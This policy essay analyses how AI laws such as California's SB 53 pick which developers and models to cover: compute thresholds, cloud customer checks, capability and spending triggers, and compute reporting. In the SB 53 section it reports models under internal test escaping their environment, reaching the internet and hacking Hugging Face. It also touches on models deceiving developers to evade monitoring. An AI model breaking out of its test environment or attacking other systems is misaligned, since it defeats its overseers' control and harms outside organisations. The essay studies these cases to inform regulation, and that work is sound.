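Privacy groups and industry both objected to the 2024 proposal. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that the rule would make providers give customer records to the Commerce Department without the subpoena, court order or warrant that the law requires. It also warned that stores of sensitive identity data could attract attackers.

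Heim and colleagues reply that monitoring can be limited to a few companies with very large workloads. Providers would mostly use data they already have, and could keep it to themselves unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a good reply for a rule aimed at customers with tens of thousands of chips, but it doesn't address CDT's objection to the actual proposal, which would have required identity checks on every foreign customer. Heim and colleagues chose not to assess that broader measure.

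The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing the abuse of cloud services. The second objection was about abuse in general, including cyberattacks, for which a criminal may need only a few servers for a short time. That objection is weaker when the checks apply to someone who rents 38,000 chips for three months.

False alarms could be a serious problem if providers relied on automatic classification. Suppose a provider has 10,000 AI workloads, ten of which are training runs it must report, and its classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for both reportable runs and other workloads. The classifier would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs but also about 500 other workloads, so only about one report in fifty would be right.

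If the provider first narrows the search to 40 customers with enough chips for such a run, including all ten who are training, the same classifier would flag nine or ten correctly and only one or two by mistake. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the size of the run matters so much. Most of the narrowing comes from the chip count, which is a much weaker filter when a run needs only 380 chips.

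Asking customers would be a simpler way to avoid false alarms. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. This would cost little and protect confidential data, but it would add little to what developers could tell the government themselves. Heim and colleagues' plan to compare such statements with patterns of use seems a better compromise, as long as providers ask customers about a mismatch before reporting it.

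The last major drawback is that customers may leave. Foreign companies may not want a provider that reports on them to the US government, and Heim and colleagues accept that rules adopted only by the US could drive business to countries with less oversight. American providers would lose revenue, and the government could no longer monitor the customers who most wanted to avoid oversight. European privacy law could add to the difficulty, since the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements for transferring personal data to the US.

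Heim and colleagues propose common international standards and suggest that a provider could report to an allied customer's own government instead of the American one. They also consider making a country's access to advanced chips conditional on its adopting similar rules. The November 2026 rule already ties its restrictions to American-controlled chips, wherever the data centre is, so a Chinese company can't avoid them just by switching to a provider in another country that uses the same chips.

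Moving is also much harder for customers who need more chips. Few providers could offer a new customer 38,000 advanced chips at short notice, but many could probably offer 380. Providers are therefore most at risk of losing customers with smaller runs, which they would already struggle to identify.

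## Lower thresholds and triggers other than compute

California's SB 53 faced its first serious test in late July 2026, about seven months after it took effect, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these events triggered the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed the hack voluntarily.

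According to the bill's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, prompt incident reports are essential for informing public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A leading developer's models breaking into another company's systems looks like that kind of risk. When Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, he blamed the compute threshold for the gap and cited California's own review. If he is right, lowering the threshold might be enough to fix the law, but the law's text suggests that the threshold was not the main problem.

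### Why the law missed the hack

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here could mean the amount of compute used to train the models or the seriousness of what happened.

The law sets a high bar for critical safety incidents, of which it recognises four kinds. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that catastrophic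 risk has materially increased.

Press accounts of the hack mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The fourth category is the closest fit, but the models may have found a hole in their test environment without deceiving anyone, and the state may not have seen a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hack therefore probably fell outside the definition of an incident, regardless of how much compute the models had used.

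SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving any of their frontier models, released or not, so it could cover OpenAI's models even though OpenAI had not released them. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway to that total may not count yet.

Compute may have been a further reason. Without a published compute figure for the two models, outsiders can't tell whether they were above the threshold. OpenAI presumably knows, but the changes it requested in August concern other parts of the law. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to apply to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI has its own reasons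 not to ask for a lower threshold, so its silence on compute is only weak evidence that compute wasn't a factor.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have kept to SB 1047, the bill Wiener sponsored and Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its compute threshold also started at 10^26 operations, and it added a cost test, so the threshold was no wider than the present one. But its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The hack would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition, with the same compute threshold.

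The state's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations that would address all of these gaps. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and expand incident reporting. Standards for all companies would reach models below 10^26 FLOP, which fits McCandlish's account. But the recommendation to expand incident reporting as well suggests that the state doesn't see the compute threshold as the only fault.

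McCandlish's explanation is therefore incomplete at best. If California had set its threshold at 10^25 but kept its definition of an incident, OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report the hack.

California has options besides SB 53. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. But Bonta could sue only because the hack had become known, and a reporting rule is meant to ensure that such incidents do.

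### A lower threshold

The threshold may still be too high, even if it isn't why the hack went unreported. Since June, Anthropic has proposed that large developers' duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. By Epoch AI's May 2026 count, that would cover around fifteen models in addition to the three above 10^26. It would presumably also cover many of the Claude models that McCandlish described.

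David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold would cover start-ups. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $46 million at the rental price used earlier, which the best-funded start-ups can afford but most cannot. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the slower of the rates that Sastry and colleagues report, the same run will cost about $12 million in five years.

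The rest of the law determines whether a start-up that crosses the threshold has any duties. If the bill kept California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, start-ups would avoid the heavier duties however much compute they used. If the bill also lowered the threshold for California's first tier, which has no revenue test, start-ups above that threshold would have to publish a short report with each new model and disclose serious incidents. That would be a small burden for a company that has spent $46 million on one training run.

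Sacks's objection is stronger for start-ups that build on other companies' models. California's wording leaves some doubt about whether the law covers a company that only fine-tunes someone else's large model. This matters little at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because few open-weight models took that much compute to train. A threshold of 10^25 would include models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download and which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Many more small companies would then need a lawyer to tell them whether the law applied, so a bill with the lower threshold should say explicitly whether it covers companies that only fine-tune.

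The lower threshold fails if algorithms keep improving quickly, because published estimates imply that a tenfold cut keeps it effective for only seven months to about two years longer. Distillation also gets around it, since the student model in the earlier example would stay below 10^25 even under the European counting method.

### Changing the threshold over time

When California passed SB 53, people worried at least as much that the threshold would catch too many developers as that it would catch too few. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), says the annual review is a response to "scope creep", since cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise thought the major companies still below the threshold would probably cross it soon, but it also warned that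 better algorithms might produce more capable and riskier models below it.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the warning was at least as accurate as the forecast. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, which is a good reason to let officials raise or lower the threshold.

How well revision works depends on how fast it happens. The first review by California's Department of Technology is due by 1 January 2027. A bill passed in response that year would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, a threshold that was right at the time of the review would be 3 to 60 times too high, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Legislators could allow for the delay by initially setting the threshold lower than needed, but they would have to forecast algorithmic progress to do so.

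An agency could update a law's thresholds or definitions faster than a legislature could, and California has twice considered allowing this. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have had the state's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds by regulation, and the original definition would have stayed in place if the agency had not done so before January 2027. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a version that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. A later Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed this power in the last rounds of amendments, when they also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

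Companies have reason to prefer a threshold that only the legislature can change, because a training run takes months to plan and developers want to know before the run starts which rules will apply. An agency could address this by giving notice of each change and applying it only to runs that begin afterwards. But it would still lack the compute and capability figures it needs to choose a better threshold.

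A relative threshold would change automatically. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest run so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If leading developers switched to smaller runs because their algorithms had improved, the threshold would eventually fall too, as long as the law counted only recent runs.

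However, a developer couldn't tell whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which most of them keep secret. The government would have to collect every developer's total and announce the result.

A relative threshold also stops covering older capabilities as the frontier advances. If the largest run grew to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover a new model trained with 10^26, even if better algorithms had made it more capable than the models that first worried legislators. That is acceptable if the danger depends on relative capability, but a serious mistake if it depends on absolute capability, as it may with biological weapons.

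### Testing what models can do

A law could set its threshold by capability instead of compute. It could apply to any model that reaches a certain score on hacking tests, or that could give a novice substantial help with a pathogen. The law would then cover models that became this capable through better algorithms, distillation or longer reasoning, as long as the tests measured the effects of those methods.

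The EU already uses criteria other than compute in a limited way. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the model's benchmark results and its number of business and other users, as well as its size and training compute. The Commission can therefore act on a dangerous model that used little compute, but it has to find out about the model first.

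The California Assembly's July 2025 analysis describes a milder approach. Committee amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to state capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document what they had done in response. These duties would still have applied to developers based on compute and revenue, but what a developer had to do about each model would have depended on the model's test results.

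Keeping compute for the first step avoids a problem with capability triggers, which is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires the developer to test it. If only developers who suspect a dangerous capability have to run the tests, developers who prefer not to find out are exempt. If every developer has to run them, the law imposes its most expensive duty on the developers of thousands of harmless models.

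A trigger based on capability also comes late, because a developer can test capability only once there is a model to test. OpenAI's models escaped while the company was still testing them. A rule that applied only after a model failed a test could have come too late to prevent that hack, although a test partway through training might have given some warning.

Pretraining loss is a possible compromise, because a developer can often predict it and can measure it before the later stages of training. In November 2026, according to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. These limits would be voluntary and would not trigger legal duties, but a legislature could write a law that uses loss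 as a trigger.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so a legal threshold based on it would have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same. Such a threshold would work best if most progress came from pre-training, but then a compute threshold adjusted for better algorithms would also work fairly well.

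Even a perfect measure of capability would miss some differences in risk. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and jailbreak (use prompts to get past their safety training) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's models were below 10^26 FLOP, so SB 53 didn't cover them. A capability threshold low enough to include them would still have grouped them with competing models that were much harder to misuse.

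### Revenue, spending and rules for companies

Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. But California's law applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers covered. To cover a high-revenue company that trains efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold, the law would have to apply those duties to companies that exceed either one.

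Revenue is also a poor measure of companies that have not started selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product. Spending on AI research would have been a better measure of what such a company could build. It includes experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, regardless of how a company divides them between models. It is also harder to keep low than the size of a single training run.

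In 2025, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argued that rules for frontier AI should apply to the companies that develop it rather than to particular models, and that the trigger could be, for example, a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of what a regulator cares about, such as how a company protects its weights or uses unreleased models, concerns the company as a whole. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), but the paper predates the move, and almost any version of its proposal would subject OpenAI to regulation.

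The Hugging Face hack supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case. A rule covering everything a company does would have applied to OpenAI's models regardless of how much compute they had used or whether their training was complete. The rule would still have needed a definition of an incident that included the hack. SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports currently concern only frontier models, so even a company that is clearly a large frontier developer can have very capable models that they don't cover.

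The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative filed with the California Attorney General, combines several kinds of trigger. Its measures of a company's scale are:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
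- training with more than 10^26 FLOP, or a figure set later by a new state commission
- more than 500 employees working on AI

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, says a company would also have to do substantial AI research in the state and control a system above a capability threshold chosen by the commission. Most of the scale measures would still work if training runs got smaller. The capability requirement would exempt large companies whose AI is harmless. Because scale narrows the field first, the commission would not have to test every developer in California.

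An example with four hypothetical developers shows how much the choice of trigger matters. A leading company has $20 billion in revenue, spends $10 billion on research and keeps its largest training run to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A well-funded start-up has no revenue, spends $2 billion and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A smaller start-up has $10 million in revenue, spends $150 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A biology laboratory spends $20 million and trains a specialised model with 10^23 FLOP. In this example, every model except the smaller start-up's is dangerous.

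| Trigger | Leading company | Well-funded start-up | Smaller start-up | Biology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | No | No | No | No |
| Above 10^25 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above $1 billion in research spending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accurate capability tests of every model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

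California's heavier duties, in the first row, would apply to none of the four. The research-spending trigger classifies three of them correctly without any testing. It misclassifies the biology laboratory, and it would also misclassify a small company that distilled a dangerous model or fine-tuned one it had downloaded. A company-based rule is a good choice as long as dangerous capabilities appear first at companies that spend heavily. It becomes much less effective once those capabilities are easy to copy, and no trigger based on size would be adequate then.

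A smaller problem is that spending figures arrive late. A company's accounts show what it spent last year, so a fast-growing developer could train several important models before the law covered it. A law could address this by counting planned spending, much as California's current definition includes a developer that intends to cross the compute threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger by saying they never meant it to be one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that may deserve attention. Closer examination, including tests of what the models can do, then determines which precautions they need. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, defends thresholds on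 similar grounds. It argues that no other measure is as easy to estimate before training, as cheap to calculate and as easy for an outsider to check as compute. A compute threshold also spares nearly all developers from further questions.

This works well for one kind of error. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the examination that follows should clear it, and the developer loses only some time and money. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody examines it, so no later step can correct the mistake. A first filter should therefore miss few dangerous models, even if that means flagging many harmless ones.

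Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, of which 10 need a closer look. A threshold of 10^26 selects four models, all of them among the 10, but it is a poor filter because it misses the other six. A threshold of 10^25 selects 20 models, including eight of the 10. With the lower threshold, officials examine 16 more models and find four more of the 10, or one for every four extra examinations. If an examination costs $1 million, the lower threshold is worth having as long as finding each additional model is worth more than $4 million, a modest sum compared with what a serious cyberattack can cost.

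If a threshold misses many frontier models, the filter defence therefore supports lowering it or adding a second trigger, not leaving it as it is. Heim and Koessler would probably accept this, since they recommend updating thresholds and using other measures alongside them. They argue for compute thresholds in general, and 10^26 is only one possible value.

The number of frontier models that California's threshold misses is still uncertain. If Vladimir Nesov is right that Anthropic's very best models are above it, the law still identifies the company and its most capable models, and the models it misses are those just behind. That would be tolerable if the threshold is meant to identify leading companies, but not if it is meant to identify every model that could break into another company's systems.

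The defence is also harder to apply to California, because SB 53 has no second stage that could correct the threshold's errors. A developer whose model exceeds 10^26 has duties under the law whatever later tests show, and the state has no power to add a model below the threshold on the basis of its capabilities. The European rules allow exceptions in both directions, so they come much closer to using compute as a filter.

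California could keep the 10^26 threshold and also cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. A developer would then have to be both small and efficient to fall outside the law. This looks better than only lowering the compute threshold, because it would last longer if algorithms kept improving and would cover fewer start-ups. California would still need capability tests or separate rules for specialised models and for powerful models from small developers.

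The November recommendations suggest having no filter, at least for the baseline standards. They are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Standards that apply to all AI companies can't miss a frontier model because it used too little compute. But the recommendations also call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and testing every company that trains a model would overwhelm the few organisations able to do it. Legislators would probably have to decide who gets tested first, and *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

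## Compute reports as situational awareness

Defenders of compute reporting can best reply to critics that the figures give officials situational awareness, meaning knowledge of who is developing what AI, at what scale and how fast. Legislators deciding which companies to test first need to know which ones are advancing fastest and why. Defenders can therefore accept that 10^26 FLOP no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones and still want governments to collect compute figures.

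The case for using compute reports to keep officials informed about AI development relies on two facts. First, if officials know both what a model can do and how much compute went into it, they can work out how efficient the developer's methods have become. Second, a company's total compute limits how many experiments and copies of its models it can run.

### Telling scale from algorithms

Rearranging the earlier formula for effective compute gives:

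efficiency = effective compute / training compute

Officials can roughly estimate effective compute from test results, by asking how much compute a developer with older methods would have needed for the same scores. But without knowing how much compute training actually used, they can't calculate efficiency. They would see models improving and couldn't tell whether decoupling had begun.

Suppose a company's training compute and its efficiency each tripled every year for several years, so its effective compute grew ninefold a year. Then the pace doubles, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in one year. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

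| | Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | 3× | 3× | 9× |
| Acceleration from scale | 27× | 3× | 81× |
| Acceleration from algorithms | 3× | 27× | 81× |

Test results would look the same whether an acceleration came from scale or from algorithms, but the outlook would be different. An acceleration from scale would soon become too expensive to continue. At constant prices, a training run that costs $460 million would cost about $335 billion after two years of 27-fold annual growth in compute. The existing thresholds would still cover the new models. An acceleration from algorithms could continue without many more chips. At the same rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 about eight months later.

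Outsiders faced this problem in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored far above the previous trend. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might be a real acceleration, but could equally have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret. *Over eight months of progress in two* lists more training compute as another likely factor. A single training compute figure from Anthropic would have greatly narrowed the possible explanations.

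OpenAI's figures pose the same puzzle. In November, the company published the pre-training loss of 13 models, measured on computer code it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The same loss curve could result from different combinations of training compute and efficiency gains. If every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 11 per cent, as in the earlier illustration of scaling laws, a fall from 0.9 to 0.744 takes roughly 45 times as much effective compute. OpenAI could have achieved this with 45 times the training compute and unchanged methods, or with three times the compute and methods 15 times as efficient.

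In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) favours the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used the extra compute it had available. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Compute totals for the 13 models would help a lot in testing gw's explanation, but they wouldn't settle Ord's doubt.

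Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan warned at the same time that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a measure. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz still considers loss a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. That is a good reason to collect loss figures, but officials need compute figures too, because they can't measure efficiency without knowing how much compute was used.

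Officials also need to know how a developer divided its training compute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning might therefore explain Anthropic's acceleration, with the effect coming a year later than at OpenAI. An official who knew how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning each year could check whether the timing matches.

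Even good compute figures would give only an approximate answer. A distilled model looks extremely efficient if officials leave out the teacher model's compute, and test scores convert poorly into effective compute when models score near the maximum. But an official trying to distinguish a threefold improvement in efficiency from a 27-fold one can tolerate large errors.

### Experiments and copies

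A company's largest training run uses only part of its compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that when progress came from scaling up pre-training, regulators could track companies by the resources they used, and that newer methods make this harder. That is true of reports on single runs but less true of reports on a company's total compute, because reinforcement learning, experiments and agents all need chips.

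A company's total computing power sets a rough limit on how many copies of a model it can run. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^19 operations a second. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token needs 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second. The chips could run about 1.5 million copies at once, or fewer in practice, because chips generating text often run well below 30 per cent of peak speed. If those copies can do research, officials can use the size of the cluster to estimate how large an automated workforce the company could have.

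Experiments need compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of improvement in algorithms depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

pace ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress is only 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that the extra compute would then account for much of the speedup.

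The relationship between compute and algorithmic progress is probably looser than the formula implies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute developers needed to invent 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the techniques that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. But Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much. A large stock of chips therefore shows that a company can test many ideas, but a company with few chips could still make an important discovery.

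Anthropic's safety policy already depends on these distinctions. It has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. An outsider can't check such a statement without knowing how fast the company's compute grew.

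### What a report is worth

Information has value only if it can change a decision. Analysts measure that value by comparing how well the decision turns out with and without it:

value of a report = expected loss without it − expected loss with it

Suppose a legislature must choose between regulating very large training runs and regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research. Its members think each choice is equally likely to be right, and the wrong one would mean a loss of 10 points. Whichever they choose, the expected loss is half of 10, or 5. If compute reports point to the right choice 80 per cent of the time and the legislature follows them, the expected loss falls to 20 per cent of 10, or 2. The reports are therefore worth 3 points, minus the cost of collecting them.

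If the legislature would pass the same law whatever the reports showed, the expected loss would stay at 5 and the reports would have no value. Their value also depends on what officials already know and how well they interpret the figures.

| Situation | Expected loss without reports | Expected loss with reports | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other evidence; reports right 80% of the time | 5 | 2 | 3 |
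| Same reports, but officials won't change course | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Same reports, but public estimates are already right 70% of the time | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Same reports, but officials are already 90% sure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Officials trust the reports but read them correctly only 40% of the time | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Officials who are already 90 per cent sure gain nothing from a report, because one contrary report would still leave them 69 per cent sure of their original choice. The last row shows why reporting isn't automatically a no-regret policy, even if it costs nothing.

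Compute figures could change decisions that governments face, such as whether to revise a threshold or which models to test first. The figures are less useful where the officials who review the threshold can only give advice, as in California.

The row on public estimates matters because governments already have these estimates to work from. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* covers the leading developers and is free to read. A reporting law adds precision and coverage. For example, Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's chips is wide, and Google could presumably give a much narrower one. The extra precision would help a lot if officials want to know whether Google's research compute grew by half or tripled, but not at all if they need to know only that Google is very large.

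### What companies have disclosed

Some of the most useful figures so far come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The filing put the company's compute costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

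These figures are more informative when read with Sam McCandlish's statement about training compute, which no law required him to make. Anthropic's spending was quadrupling every year while most of its new models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Together, the figures show that the company was putting most of its growing resources into research and didn't need a record-breaking training run for each new model. A reader might have thought the company was holding back if they knew only about the models, or assumed ever larger training runs if they knew only about the spending.

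This is good evidence that compute data can still inform officials after a threshold has stopped working. It is weaker evidence for the existing reporting laws, because neither disclosure was made under one. Securities law also covers only companies that sell shares to the public. Those companies report their costs in dollars, which convert only roughly into FLOP because companies pay very different prices for chips.

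Anthropic had already published a more detailed breakdown in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-led research took about 12 per cent.

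Neither percentage measures effort directly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic also estimated that by August Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That is about twice the share of compute, so an official who used one figure to estimate the other would be badly wrong. A single week is also a small sample, and a company that publishes figures for one week a year could choose a week with no large training run under way.

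In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to uses such as AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would verify these reports by confirming that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and by looking for chips the company hasn't told them about.

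The older kind of compute report is still useful in the plan, because a record of clusters and chip sales would help find hidden chips. But reporting how a company allocates its compute adds new information. A notice that a training run has passed 10^26 FLOP doesn't show how much compute the company uses for experiments, which Lifland thinks matter more. If governments delay only large training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods, and capability could jump when the runs resume.

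### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of a company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the internal data they saw included measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each domain, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts.

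METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. That multiple falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

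Compute data helped explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In May, outsiders could not rule this out for Mythos. Cotra estimates that if compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency must have been improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and AI may have been making researchers' labour roughly ten times as productive.

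METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, assuming Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity. They are partly discussing different quantities, since METR's confident statement is about training compute and Tadepalli's assumption is about research compute. Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, not from a published figure, and total spending doesn't show whether it happened.

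If research compute explains much of the acceleration, limiting it should be an effective way to slow progress, as Tadepalli argues. If AI labour explains nearly all of it, restricting how companies use their models for research might work better. Officials would probably learn more about which to choose from an audited breakdown of how companies used their compute over the past two years than from any number of notices about runs above 10^26 FLOP.

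METR might have supplied part of the answer. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. A voluntary assessment can tell the public a great deal, but the company can decide what to leave out.

METR also needed far more than compute figures to reach its conclusions. Its assessment therefore supports collecting compute figures alongside other information, but gives little reason to think officials could have learned the same things from compute reports alone.

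### False reassurance

Misreading a compute report may be worse than never seeing it. If officials assume that a smaller training run means a company has slowed down, they will be misled when better algorithms are making progress fastest. Under a rule that requires notice only of runs above 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models, and an official might have taken the lack of reports as good news.

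Yes-or-no answers make this mistake easier. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

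The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader told only that the figure was below 2 would have been much less concerned than one who saw 1.97. Compute thresholds have the same defect. Officials can avoid it by asking companies for the actual amount of compute used to train each important model, along with the results of capability tests.

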